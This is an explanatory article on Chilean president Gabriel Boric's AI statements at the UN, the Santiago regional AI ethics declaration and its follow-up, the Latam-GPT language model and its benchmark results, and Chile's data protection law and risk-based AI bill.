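# Gabriel Boric on AI ethics, Chile's AI bill and Latin American AI governance

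## Who is Gabriel Boric, and what has he said about artificial intelligence?

Gabriel Boric Font is a Chilean politician who was President of Chile from 11 March 2022 to 11 March 2026. He took office at 36, younger than any previous Chilean president. ChatGPT came out in his first year, and his government repeatedly worked on artificial intelligence (AI) for the rest of his term. It co-hosted a regional forum on AI ethics in Santiago in October 2023, sent Congress a bill to regulate AI in May 2024, and backed Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America.

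Boric comes from Punta Arenas, in the far south of Chile, and studied law at the University of Chile, where he finished the courses but never took the degree. He also worked there as an assistant on a human rights course. In December 2011 he defeated Camila Vallejo, later his government's spokeswoman, for the presidency of the university's student federation, and he became one of the main voices of the student protests. Voters in the Magallanes region elected him to the Chamber of Deputies in 2013 and again in 2017. During the mass unrest of late 2019 he signed, in his own name and without his party, the agreement that opened the way to a new constitution. Two years later he won the presidential runoff against José Antonio Kast, a far-right politician, with nearly 56% of the vote. Boric could not seek a second term immediately because Chile does not allow consecutive presidential terms. Kast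 won the next election and has since changed course on the AI bill. Boric remains a member of the Broad Front (Frente Amplio), a left-wing party, and holds no elected office.

### UNESCO, risk tiers and how a Chilean bill moves

Much of Chile's work on AI draws on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation is not legally binding. Its principles are based on human rights and human dignity, and include proportionality, fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. It also sets out actions for governments in fields such as data policy, education and health, and opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. UNESCO designed a readiness assessment to measure how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation.

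Risk-based regulation is the usual way to turn principles of this kind into specific duties for companies. The more harm a use of AI could do, the stricter the rules, which range from no duties to a ban. The model is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved on 13 March 2024. Primicias' *Resolución histórica*, a report from Ecuador, described it as the first law of its kind in the world. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It puts heavy duties (risk management, documentation, human oversight) on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Chatbots and deepfakes mostly carry a duty of disclosure, and spam filters face no new requirements.

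This approach is attractive because it puts the burden on the most dangerous uses. But lawmakers have to write the lists of uses in advance, and a general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single use to list. The Europeans later added separate rules for such models. Boric's government sent its own bill to Congress eight weeks after the European Parliament's vote.

A Chilean bill begins as either a message from the president or a motion from members of Congress. Only the president may propose certain measures, including new public bodies and new spending. The bill goes first to either the Chamber of Deputies or the Senate, where a committee studies it. The chamber then votes on the general idea, meaning whether to legislate on the matter at all. If that vote passes, legislators and the president can propose amendments (a substitute amendment replaces the whole text), and the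 chamber votes on the articles. The other chamber then repeats these steps. If it changes anything, the bill returns to the first chamber, and if the two still disagree, a joint committee looks for a compromise. The president can attach an urgency to a bill, which gives Congress a deadline.

### The speeches at the United Nations

Boric first addressed the UN General Assembly on 20 September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT was released, and did not mention AI. Sixteen days earlier, Chileans had voted 62% to 38% against the draft constitution he supported, and the verbatim record shows him explaining that defeat (United Nations, 2022). He traced the unrest of 2019 to inequality, warned other leaders that the same could happen in their countries, and argued that the solution is more democracy, not less. His later remarks on AI are based on this argument about what happens to a democracy when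 people stop believing that it works for them.

Boric turned to AI the following year. In *El Presidente de la República Gabriel Boric Font interviene ante la Asamblea* (Boric, 2023), delivered on 20 September 2023, he set the Assembly three urgent tasks: to look after democracy, to act on the climate crisis, and to give technological change an ethical framework. He said this change was comparable only to the Industrial Revolution and was altering how people relate to one another, think, produce and work. He also said that every great technological shift has been a chance to build fairer societies, but creates new injustice when people handle it badly.

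Boric's only concrete case came from Spain, where a mother in Almendralejo, a town he did not name, had reported youths for using AI to make fake nude images of their classmates. He treated this as more than an insult to the girls' honour, saying it violated their integrity, their privacy and their right to be a person.

Boric then said that everyone had a duty to reach a multilateral consensus on an ethical framework for developing and using technologies such as AI. The framework should bring human rights into research and innovation, protect the freedom and dignity of persons and of peoples, and take account of sustainable development. This is very close to the UNESCO Recommendation, though he did not mention it. He also did not propose a treaty, an agency or a date. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was more specific and wanted a UN body for AI modelled on the International Atomic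 Energy Agency, as Primicias reported the next spring. Boric never asked for anything like that in his UN speeches.

The example also supports his remedy only loosely. The girls in Almendralejo needed police, a court and a school that would act, which are national or local matters. An international framework could cover the companies that build and distribute such tools, and he may have had that in mind, but he didn't say so.

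In 2023, Boric was mostly worried about who would gain from AI. He said societies should manage its opportunities before they become threats and deepen existing inequalities between and within countries. He cited the Congreso Futuro, Chile's yearly public festival of science and ideas, as an example of how the country does this. He also said technology should unite people, help the most vulnerable and confront disinformation. He claimed, "with humility, but also with pride", that Chile had the conditions to become a Latin American reference point for AI, and said his government would work towards that. He did not say what those conditions were. A month later, ministers and officials from the region met in Santiago to discuss AI ethics.

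A year later, Boric spoke at the UN twice in two days. On 23 September 2024 he addressed the Summit of the Future. The United Nations' page *President of Chile Addresses Summit of the Future* notes that the summit had adopted a Pact for the Future with a Global Digital Compact attached. In that compact, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular international dialogue about governing it. Boric did not mention AI. According to the verbatim record, the United Nations' *Asamblea General Documentos oficiales Septuagésimo noveno período de sesiones 6a sesión plenaria* (2024), he spoke about the unease he saw across the world, how few of the UN's development goals were on course, and above all the veto in the Security Council. He came closest to technology when he said that the "democratization of information" obliges governments to explain their decisions better. Speakers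 had five minutes, and he stopped in the middle of a sentence. The president of Guyana, who spoke next, warned that AI could widen the gap between countries unless they closed the digital divide.

The next day, in the General Assembly's main debate, Boric made his strongest statement on the subject. The prepared text, the United Nations' *Ideas fuerza para la intervención de S.E. en el debate general* (2024), begins with a commitment to policies, ethical frameworks and regulation for AI. Boric said that AI applications reproduce prejudices and stereotypes because developers train them on data that already contains these biases. He argued from history that letting companies regulate themselves does not work, though he gave no historical example. He wanted the international community to demand traceable algorithms, data audits, and human intervention to correct errors. Without them, he warned,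 the world could see the "digital extermination" of non-dominant cultures within a few years.

He left the mechanism behind that phrase mostly implicit, but it is presumably a feedback loop. Models learn from existing text, most of which comes from a few rich countries and a few languages, so their answers lean towards the vocabulary, examples and ideas of what is normal in that text. When people use these models to write, teach and translate, they produce more text of the same kind, and later models learn from it. Small languages and regional ways of speaking large ones become rarer each time this repeats.

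This worry is reasonable, though "extermination" is a strong word for it. His remedies also address only part of the problem. An audit can show that a dataset contains almost nothing in Mapudungun, the language of Chile's largest indigenous people, but fixing that requires collecting texts in the language and training a model on them, which is closer to the idea behind Latam-GPT.

Boric described the harm from AI in 2023 as something people do to other people with a tool, but in 2024 he saw it in the systems themselves and the companies that make them. His call for a framework had also become a short list of measures. AI had risen a little among his priorities. In 2023 he closed by naming migration, climate and pandemics as problems no country can face alone, and in 2024 he listed climate, pandemics, organised crime and the "digital revolution". He still put climate first, calling it the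 most important challenge of his generation directly after the passage on AI. He did not mention the AI bill, which had been in Congress since May, or the declaration that governments had agreed in Santiago the previous October.

In January 2025 he returned to the theme in Chile, in a speech about hyperconnectivity at the Congreso Futuro, to which he brought a mobile phone without internet. The Argentine newspaper La Nación's *Boric cuestionó la hiperconectividad y presenta su “nuevo” celular sin internet* quotes him as saying that democracies urgently need to set clear limits on the use of technology, and to include diverse ethical and political perspectives when they do. He also praised Chilean work on AI in medicine. His UN speech on 23 September 2025 no longer mentioned AI. In *S.E. El Presidente de la República, Gabriel Boric Font, realiza intervención*, Boric (2025) spoke about Gaza,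 Ukraine, the oceans and Chile's nomination of former president Michelle Bachelet for UN Secretary-General.

### Catastrophic risk

Boric does not talk about people losing control of AI systems, or about AI as a cause of mass death, in any of these five speeches. The closest he comes is near the end of the AI passage in the 2024 text, where he recalls the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's "Zeroth Law", which says that a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. He may not have said this line aloud, since the United Nations' English summary of the speech as delivered includes his remarks on bias, distrust of large companies and "digital extermination" but does not mention Asimov.

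Even on paper, it is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. Boric introduced the law right after saying that AI could make a tremendous contribution to the world, and he didn't connect it to any scenario or policy. The "corrective human intervention" he asked for a few lines earlier was meant to fix biased output, not to deal with a system that resists correction.

His government endorsed stronger language about AI than he used himself. Chile was among the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI safety summit in November 2023, which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Chile's position on AI weapons also appears in official papers rather than in his speeches. In a submission to the UN on military AI, Chile reported that it had taken part in the international summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul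 in 2024, endorsed the documents from both, and hosted a regional workshop. Diplomats drafted these commitments for the Chilean state. When Boric himself spoke about AI, he kept to rights, inequality, culture and democracy.

### Disinformation, and the meetings with Lula and Sánchez

Boric took up disinformation before he took up AI. In the 2023 speech, he called for confronting it through institutions and without hang-ups, as part of the first task, looking after democracy. His government had already created an Advisory Commission against Disinformation in June 2023, with members from universities and civil society, to study the problem and report to the science ministry and the government communications ministry, which Vallejo headed.

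The opposition and parts of the press objected on free speech grounds. They argued that a government should not appoint people to define what counts as false, because much of what it would like to call false is criticism of itself. Ministers replied that the commission could only advise. It had no power to monitor the media, take down content or punish anyone.

The ministers were right about the commission's powers, since a body that writes reports cannot censor a newspaper. The objection is stronger against what might follow. Once a state has an official account of disinformation, a later law can attach duties and penalties to it, and a later government can apply them. The ministers' reply does not address that concern, because that government would be using powers the commission never had.

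Abroad, Boric worked on the same problem with Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the president of Brazil, and Pedro Sánchez, the prime minister of Spain. He had begun on his own in 2023, when he told the UN General Assembly that he and Chile's four living former presidents had signed a commitment to democracy and human rights, and invited other leaders to join it. In September 2024 he took part in a meeting on defending democracy against extremism, which Lula and Sánchez convened in New York alongside the General Assembly.

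He then hosted the follow-up, titled "Democracia Siempre" (Democracy Always), on 21 July 2025 at La Moneda, the presidential palace in Santiago. Lula, Sánchez, Gustavo Petro of Colombia and Yamandú Orsi of Uruguay attended. The agenda covered democracy and multilateral cooperation, inequality, and digital technology together with disinformation. AI and the platforms were therefore part of a case about democracy, much as they are in his speeches. Boric told the press that "something big is being born here". La Nación's report on the day, *Chile*, gives his list of other leaders who had sent their support, among them Claudia Sheinbaum of Mexico, Mette Frederiksen of Denmark, Keir Starmer of Britain and Mark Carney of Canada.

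The participants' commitments were political, because declarations from meetings like these create no legal duties for platforms or for the governments that sign them. When the group met again in New York that September, Boric described its purpose as finding the failings of democracy, seeking ways to correct them and improving people's lives. That purpose leaves each government free to decide what to do about social media or AI.

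In the same speech, Boric came closest to answering the critics of his commission. He said he could and should respect differences of opinion, and he listed unrestricted respect for freedom of expression among Chile's principles. But he said that a claim made from the same podium that day, that global warming does not exist, was "not an opinion, it is a lie". In his view, people can argue about how to deal with warming, or about how the Nazis came to rule much of Europe, but not about whether warming or the Holocaust is real. They can study the side effects of a vaccine, but they cannot claim without proof that vaccines cause autism. These cases are easy to judge, but a fact-checker or a platform in the middle of an election campaign mostly faces claims that are half true or that nobody can check in time, and Boric offered no test for those.

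## What did Chile and its neighbours agree and build together?

At the Santiago forum in October 2023, 20 governments signed a declaration on ethical AI. In February 2026 Boric launched Latam-GPT, which Chilean researchers had built with partners across Latin America. Both efforts responded to the complaint that the region uses AI but has little say in how it works, and both have continued since he left office.

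### The forum of October 2023

Chile's science ministry organised the forum on 23 and 24 October with UNESCO and CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Officials, companies, academics and civil society groups met at the foreign ministry. The science ministry's press release, carried by Mediabanco (2023), lists 18 countries at the first day. Their delegations negotiated a joint declaration that afternoon and signed it the next day at La Moneda. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) names 20 signatories, adding Cuba and Ecuador. Inria Chile (2023), the local centre of a French research institute, put attendance at more than 30 countries, but the two lists of countries support the lower figures.

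The opening speakers were Boric's foreign minister, Alberto van Klaveren, his science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO and Sergio Díaz-Granados of CAF. Boric did not give the opening address. In its account of the signing, InvestChile credits Etcheverry and does not mention Boric, although the signing took place in the presidential palace. On the forum's second day, Javiera Toro, the minister of social development, called for "multilateral consensus, to create an ethical framework" for new technologies. Boric had asked the UN for almost exactly the same thing a month earlier.

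Etcheverry wanted Latin America to have bargaining power in talks on governing AI. The UN was due to present a proposal by December, and she said it would be historic if the region arrived at those talks as a bloc. In Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023), she also argued that the region could cooperate early enough to create the technology and not only use it, a chance it never had with the internet.

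Rodrigo Durán of Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) was more cautious about regulation. He told the forum that officials tend to respond to public distrust by regulating, and that legislators did not yet fully understand what they were regulating. He still wanted regulation, but thought Chile first needed to catch up on data protection and cybersecurity. In his view, Europe could write its AI Act because it had years of earlier law to build on.

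### What the governments signed

The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) welcomes the UNESCO Recommendation and adopts most of its principles, from proportionality to human oversight. Its more distinctive passages are about the region's place in the industry, where the signatories want Latin Americans to take part in research and development, not merely supply raw data or low-value manual labelling. The governments also favour sharing computing power, coordinating their positions abroad and monitoring AI's effects on workers, especially young ones.

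They committed themselves to much less. The preamble stresses the demand for new legal rules, but in the operative part they only "agree to begin an analysis" of whether they need any. The document sets no deadline for a law and no penalty. A research database, CEDIA's *Declarations of Santiago*, classes it as "politically-binding". In practice, a government that ignores it risks some embarrassment. Such weak wording was probably necessary to get so many signatories, since Cuba and Venezuela would hardly have accepted a strict human rights treaty drafted in Santiago.

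The firmest decisions were procedural. The governments created a working group "with a view to" an intergovernmental AI council for the region, chose Chile to lead it, and asked Chile to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. Each country would name a contact person, and the governments would consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years.

### The working group survived, the council did not appear

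In August 2024 ministers and officials from 17 countries met in Cartagena and praised the Santiago process, according to the declaration published by Colombia's technology ministry (MinTIC, 2024). The second AI ethics summit followed in Montevideo that October. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), governments kept the working group as a permanent forum, passed its leadership from Chile to Uruguay and decided to hold a summit every year. They emphasised each country's power to set policy according to its own interests, and did not mention the council.

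They also approved a work plan, the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024), with eleven products under five headings: governance, skills, vulnerable groups, the environment, and infrastructure. The products included a survey of the region's AI rules, a method for drafting new ones, and studies of racism in AI used for public security and of the computing power the region needs. The governments gave themselves twelve months for everything except guidelines on training data, which they expected to take longer.

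Progress was slow. In March 2025, Boric's science undersecretary, Cristian Cuevas, said that Latin America needed its own model of AI governance and that more coordination was "urgently necessary". He added that many countries had no up-to-date strategy. His remarks appear in *Artificial Intelligence Is Changing the World* (2025), a press release from ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region.

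In October 2024, governments chose the Dominican Republic to host the next annual summit, as Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reported, but they did not meet there until 25 and 26 June 2026, 20 months later. The entry for OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) describes a second roadmap, which has the same five headings as the first and again covers twelve months. Planned products include a group of specialists on disinformation, a guide to responding to disinformation quickly, an online course on gender and AI, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. The Dominican Republic now chairs the working group, which remains the coordinating body. This summary does not mention the council either.

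A working group that meets has some value, particularly for small states that could not commission these studies alone. But the roadmaps mostly promise documents. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work in the region, said in SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) that the number of documents matters less than the number of countries that turn them into policy.

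In the same article, Federico Lecumberry, a Uruguayan professor of machine learning, complained that the Santo Domingo agreement omitted the word "sovereignty". Ministers had used the word in Montevideo, and it returned in November 2026, when Spain, Portugal and Latin American countries launched an AI alliance and a Madrid Declaration in the name of digital, cultural and linguistic sovereignty. Argentina and Paraguay, which had signed in Santiago, dissociated themselves this time, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026).

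### How CENIA made Latam-GPT

CENIA, which coordinated Latam-GPT, is a private corporation with public funding, according to Euronews' *What is Latam-GPT, Latin America's Spanish and Portuguese AI model* (2026). Energy Magazine reported that CENIA first planned to launch the model in June 2025. Boric presented it on 10 February 2026, a month before his term ended. CENIA released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on 1 June.

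According to the LatamGPT Team's model card, *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026), the team built its model on Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta. The team continued training Llama on about 297 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tuned the result on examples of instructions and conversations.

More than 75 institutions helped gather the text. Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, a slide deck by the head of the model's pre-training, lists universities, national libraries and congresses as sources, and says web crawlers had never collected much of this material. He also says that Latin American names, places and dialect words appear so rarely in ordinary web data that a model gets little training on them. The team therefore raised their share with targeted collection and synthetic text.

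The corpus covers 20 countries, but not Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, or Suriname, which all signed the Santiago Declaration. The model works properly only in Spanish, Portuguese and English. The data includes material about Indigenous peoples, but CENIA has not optimised the model for their languages, so it does not yet do much about the loss of small languages that Boric warned of at the UN.

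Latam-GPT was cheap to build. Particle.news' *Chile Launches Latam-GPT, Open-Source AI Model Built for Latin America* puts funding for the first version at about $550,000, with training on Amazon's cloud. CAF contributed, and CENIA added its own resources. Florez estimates that the continued training cost $360,000, against $1.2 million to train a model of the same size from scratch on two trillion tokens. The estimate assumes that computation equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so cutting the tokens from two trillion to 300 billion cuts the computation by 85%.

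Boric launched Latam-GPT at the studios of the public broadcaster TVN, in a ceremony that began with a poem by Gabriela Mistral, TVR reported. He spoke about Bad Bunny's Super Bowl show and the artist Alfredo Jaar, who had both insisted that America is more than the United States. According to La Nación, he then argued that such expression also needs language, that AI now shapes language whether people like it or not, and that they should therefore treat it as an opportunity, not a threat. He said that Latam-GPT made the region an "active and sovereign player" in the economy of the future. He added, "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu", according to an AFP report carried in SpaceDaily's *Latam-GPT* (2026).

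### How good is it?

CENIA published the model's weights without any test results. In *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026), Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher who knows some of the team, compared the model with the original Llama and two newer, smaller open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. CHOCLO, the test of regional knowledge, is CENIA's own set of more than 100,000 questions on subjects such as food, wildlife and public figures.

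| Test (score out of 100) | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American culture (CHOCLO) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning in Spanish (MMLU-ProX) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics in Spanish (MGSM) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

The general scores fell because of catastrophic forgetting. Training on new text changes the weights that hold a model's old abilities, so the model can lose abilities that the new text does not exercise. The team knew about this problem. Florez reports a drop from 73% to 63% on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, and his slides show experiments with different learning rates and with mixing science material back in.

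Araujo concludes that regional data improved Latam-GPT's local knowledge, because newer models had never seen the relevant facts. The gain from regional training was real but small, at 1.9 points on CHOCLO. The original Llama, without CENIA's corpus, already beat Gemma by more than six points. It also has over twice as many parameters in which to store rare facts, so size probably explains most of Latam-GPT's lead over the newer models.

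### Is this sovereignty?

Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) defines sovereign AI as a country's or region's ability to control its AI systems so that they fit its interests, laws and culture. Supporters of Latam-GPT want that control for two reasons, and the evidence for each is different.

One argument for a regional project is that foreign models answer questions about Latin America poorly. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia articles to generate over 23,000 multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture and a similar set about Spain. When asked in Spanish, every model they tested scored higher on the questions about Spain. The gap was about ten points for one Qwen model, 5.8 points for the small version of Mistral, a French model, and 2.2 for the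 large version. Some of the gap may exist because the questions about Spain were easier. The bias is real, but a better general model can reduce it without a regional project. PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish, scored 82.0% on the Latin American questions in Spanish, between GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-medium.

The other reason is control. Florez asks who will decide what companies fine-tune, censor, price out of reach or discontinue, and he expects whoever owns the models to capture the gains in productivity while everyone else pays rent. Latam-GPT helps a little, since nobody else can switch off a model that a ministry runs on its own machines. But Latam-GPT started from Meta's weights, remains under Meta's licence, and needed Nvidia chips. The project's Hugging Face page, *LATAM GPT*, describes the model as "built entirely in the region". Araujo accepts that description for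 the data collection and training but not for the weights.

By Florez's figures, training a model from scratch would have removed the dependence on Meta and added less than a million dollars in computing costs. It would also have produced a much weaker model, because Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and CENIA's alternative plan had two trillion. CENIA reasonably chose a more capable model over more independence, since the budget didn't allow both. Even so, Gemma and Qwen had overtaken CENIA's model on general tests by the time it came out.

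Araujo would put the money into data instead. A good open corpus goes out of date more slowly than a model, and any developer can train a model on it or have a model look things up in it. One objection is that foreign companies would still decide whether to use it. Building a model also trains people, which was part of Boric's case at the launch, where he promised more scientific specialisation, better infrastructure and new networks of collaboration (Marca Chile, 2026). Brookings doubts that the region can keep those people, since many of its best researchers leave for higher pay. It also doubts that the region's institutions will keep paying for updates.

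Araujo's plan looks like better value for representing the region's culture. Building local skills is the stronger argument for training a model, but those skills last only if second and third versions follow. When CENIA released the weights, it had not yet released the corpus, which Araujo thinks is the most valuable part. CENIA promised in the model card to release it soon, with a data catalogue and a technical report.

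Use was modest in the first weeks, and in July 2026 the *LatamGPT* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, showed 891 downloads. Running the model at full precision takes about 140 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than most schools or town halls have. However, Brookings reported in 2025 that several Chilean municipalities were testing it to reduce school dropout and improve health services. For further training, the project planned to use a supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá, in Chile's far north. This would cost $4.5 million to $5 million, at least eight times what the first version received.

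## What did Boric's government propose for AI in Chile?

By the time Boric's government sent its AI bill to Congress on 7 May 2024, it had measured how ready Chile was for such rules and had revised the national AI policy. Congress was also finishing a new personal data law. The AI bill depends on that law because the law creates the agency that was also to enforce the AI rules. In November 2026 the agency was still not running.

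### The readiness assessment and the national policy

Chile was the first country to carry out UNESCO's readiness assessment, which covers a country's laws, society, education, economy and infrastructure and produces recommendations rather than a ranking. More than 300 Chileans took part in seven discussion groups, according to the preamble to the AI bill, Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). In the preamble, the government also says the assessment prompted it to update the national AI policy and work on new regulation.

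The previous government had published that policy in 2021, after two years of work, as a guide for the next ten years. The science ministry began updating it in 2023, revising its section on governance and ethics and its action plan. *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a slide deck from the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS), lists the policy's three axes as enabling factors, development and adoption, and governance and ethics. The action plan has 177 actions and involves 14 ministries. It does not bind companies, and a later government can abandon most of it by not carrying it out.

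In December 2023 the government also sent public bodies a circular on using AI tools responsibly. It hoped to learn, at least roughly, how much the state was using AI. It apparently did not know this five months before it proposed to regulate AI across the country.

### The data protection law and its missing agency

Law 21.719, which Chile published in December 2024 after more than seven years of debate, gives people enforceable rights, including the right to object to decisions that a computer makes by processing their personal data, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them significantly. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has expressly consented to it, or another law permits it. Even then, whoever uses the system must explain the decision, let the person give their side, and have a human review it on request. If a bank uses software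 to reject a loan application, for instance, the applicant can ask why and have an employee review the case.

This right helps people after a decision but does little to make developers test their software beforehand. The AI bill was meant to fill that gap.

The law also creates the Data Protection Agency, which can issue rules, inspect organisations and fine them. The agency should have been running by 1 June 2026, six months before the law took effect on 1 December. Marusic (2026) reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* that the agency missed this deadline and that by August the associations of large companies were asking for a postponement. They argued that companies could not be certain what the law required of them without an agency to interpret it.

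Kast's government agreed and filed a bill on 1 September to move the start to 1 December 2027, according to Carey's *Gobierno ingresa proyecto de ley que posterga en un año* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Marcelo Drago, who heads an association of data protection professionals, blamed the state for not being ready. He told Chilean radio that the government should have sent a new list of candidates for the agency's board and got it approved quickly, and that any delay should last six months at most. In Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026), he also complained that the delay rewards companies that did not prepare and leaves those that did still paying for systems that no law yet requires.

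Drago is right that the delay is unfair to companies that prepared, but a law with no agency to enforce it would not have been much fairer, since nobody could have fined their competitors. At the Senate committee's hearing in October, former senator Felipe Harboe suggested a compromise in which the law's main rules would stay in force and apply in stages. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reported that the committee unanimously backed the general idea of the bill. The bill also expands the agency's board from three members to five. The president chooses the members, and two thirds of the Senate must approve them.

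Congress then shortened the delay. By 18 November 2026 it had approved a new start date of 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). The approved text also provides for naming the board early, and El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described it as ready to become law. It still had to be promulgated and published in the official gazette before 1 December to stop the original date from applying.

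### What the AI bill covers

Boric sent the AI bill to the Chamber of Deputies as a presidential message, so its preamble is formally in his name, although it reads like the work of ministry lawyers. The bill follows the European Union's AI Act in regulating uses of AI according to their risk. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments.

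The bill applies to providers, who develop AI systems to put on the market or into service, and to deployers, who use AI systems for anything other than private purposes. Either can be a person, a company or a public body. The bill also covers importers, distributors and providers' representatives in Chile. It applies to foreign providers and deployers if someone uses their system's output in Chile. For example, a firm in Madrid that uses AI on its own servers to score Chilean loan applicants would have to follow Chilean rules once a bank in Santiago used the scores.

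There are three exemptions:

- Systems for national defence are exempt, and the defence ministry decides which ones these are in a confidential resolution.
- Research, testing and development before release are exempt if they respect fundamental rights, but tests in real conditions are not.
- Free and open-source components are exempt unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system.

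Oddly, the last exemption makes no exception for components of banned systems. Whoever ran the whole system would still break the law, but the component's supplier could argue that it was exempt.

The bill also has no separate rules for general-purpose models. A company that supplies a pre-trained model to a deployer is a "technology provider", and its only specific duty in that role is to help when the deployer has to withdraw a faulty high-risk system.

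The government sorted uses of AI into four tiers and set the fines in UTM (unidad tributaria mensual), an inflation-linked unit common in Chilean law. Peso and dollar amounts use the values BioBioChile showed on 28 October 2026, when a UTM was worth 72,151 pesos and a dollar was worth 985 pesos.

| Tier | Which systems | What the bill requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Seven uses in article 6 | A ban | 20,000 UTM (1.44 billion pesos, $1.5 million) |
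| High risk | Those with a significant risk of harm, as listed in a later regulation | Seven duties in article 8 | 10,000 UTM (722 million pesos, $730,000) |
| Limited risk | Those with a minor risk of manipulation, deception or error, also as listed later | Telling people they are dealing with AI | 5,000 UTM (361 million pesos, $370,000) |
| No evident risk | Everything else | Only the general principles | None |

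The eight general principles in article 4 apply to everyone the bill covers. Apart from consumer protection, they closely resemble those of the UNESCO Recommendation. But article 24 does not include breaches of these principles in its list of punishable infringements, so a company that ignored them would not face a fine for that alone.

### The seven bans

Article 6 bans AI systems that:

- (a) use techniques people cannot perceive to make them do things that damage their physical or mental health;
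- (b) exploit a person's weaknesses, such as age, disability or poverty, to change their behaviour substantially and cause harm;
- (c) classify people by sensitive personal data drawn from their bodies or behaviour, in a way that leads to harmful or unjustifiably discriminatory treatment;
- (d) give people general social scores that lead to treatment of that kind;
- (e) identify people live and at a distance in video from public places;
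- (f) build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras;
- (g) infer people's emotions in criminal justice, border control, workplaces or schools.

The government added a second sentence to (b) that extends the ban to systems that harm people's honour, integrity and free sexual development, especially those of children. This closely matches the Almendralejo case that Boric had raised at the UN. An app built to make fake nude images of real people would very probably be illegal. It is much less clear whether an ordinary image generator that some users misuse would be illegal too, since the sentence covers systems that "affect" a person's honour and does not require the provider to intend this.

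Ban (e) is the weakest. It exempts the police, other public security bodies and prosecutors when they want to prevent, investigate, detect or punish an offence, carry out a sentence or protect public security. Chilean law divides offences into crimes, lesser crimes and petty offences, and the exemption covers the first two. The bill says these bodies must act "in accordance with the law", but it does not itself require a judge's order, a time limit or a named suspect. The ban would stop a shopping centre from running live facial recognition on its visitors, but the police could still use it in a public square for the exempt purposes.

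The same bodies get no such exemption from (g). A police officer could use AI to find a suspect's face in a crowd, but not to judge from that face whether the suspect is nervous. This distinction is sensible because there is much better evidence that software can match faces than that it can read feelings from them.

### High-risk and limited-risk systems

Article 7 defines a high-risk system as one with a significant risk of harming people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the environment, or consumers' rights. It gives no examples. Under article 30, the science ministry names the systems in a regulation after an advisory council has proposed a list. The council must update its list at least every two years.

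This approach would let the government add new dangerous uses to the list as people invent them, without amending the statute, which in Chile can take years. But it means Congress would vote on the most important part of the bill without knowing what it covers. A government that disliked regulation could keep the list very short.

The law could also take effect before its regulation is ready. It would start to apply on the first working day of the year after publication, but the ministry would have 12 months from publication to issue the regulation. If Chile published the law in December, the bans would start within weeks, but companies might wait until the following December to learn which systems were high-risk.

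A system on the list must meet seven requirements. Its operators must assess its risks throughout its life, and manage its training data in a way that suits its purpose, as far as technically possible. They must document how it meets the law, and the system must keep logs while it runs. People who use it or receive its output must be able to understand reasonably well how it works. A trained person must be able to supervise it. It must also be accurate, robust and secure. The regulation can set easier standards for small companies.

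If a high-risk system does not meet the requirements, the operator must immediately switch it off, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Deployers also have to monitor how it performs after its release. But no outside body has to check the system before it goes on sale, so companies would mostly judge their own compliance until the agency asked for evidence. The bill also does not require an independent audit of a system's data, although four months later, at the UN, Boric called for data audits.

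The rules for limited-risk systems, such as customer service chatbots, are looser. Providers and deployers must "endeavour" to design them so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. Companies could easily dispute how much "endeavour" requires of them. The duty also covers only interaction, so nobody has to label AI-generated images or videos in newspapers or on social media.

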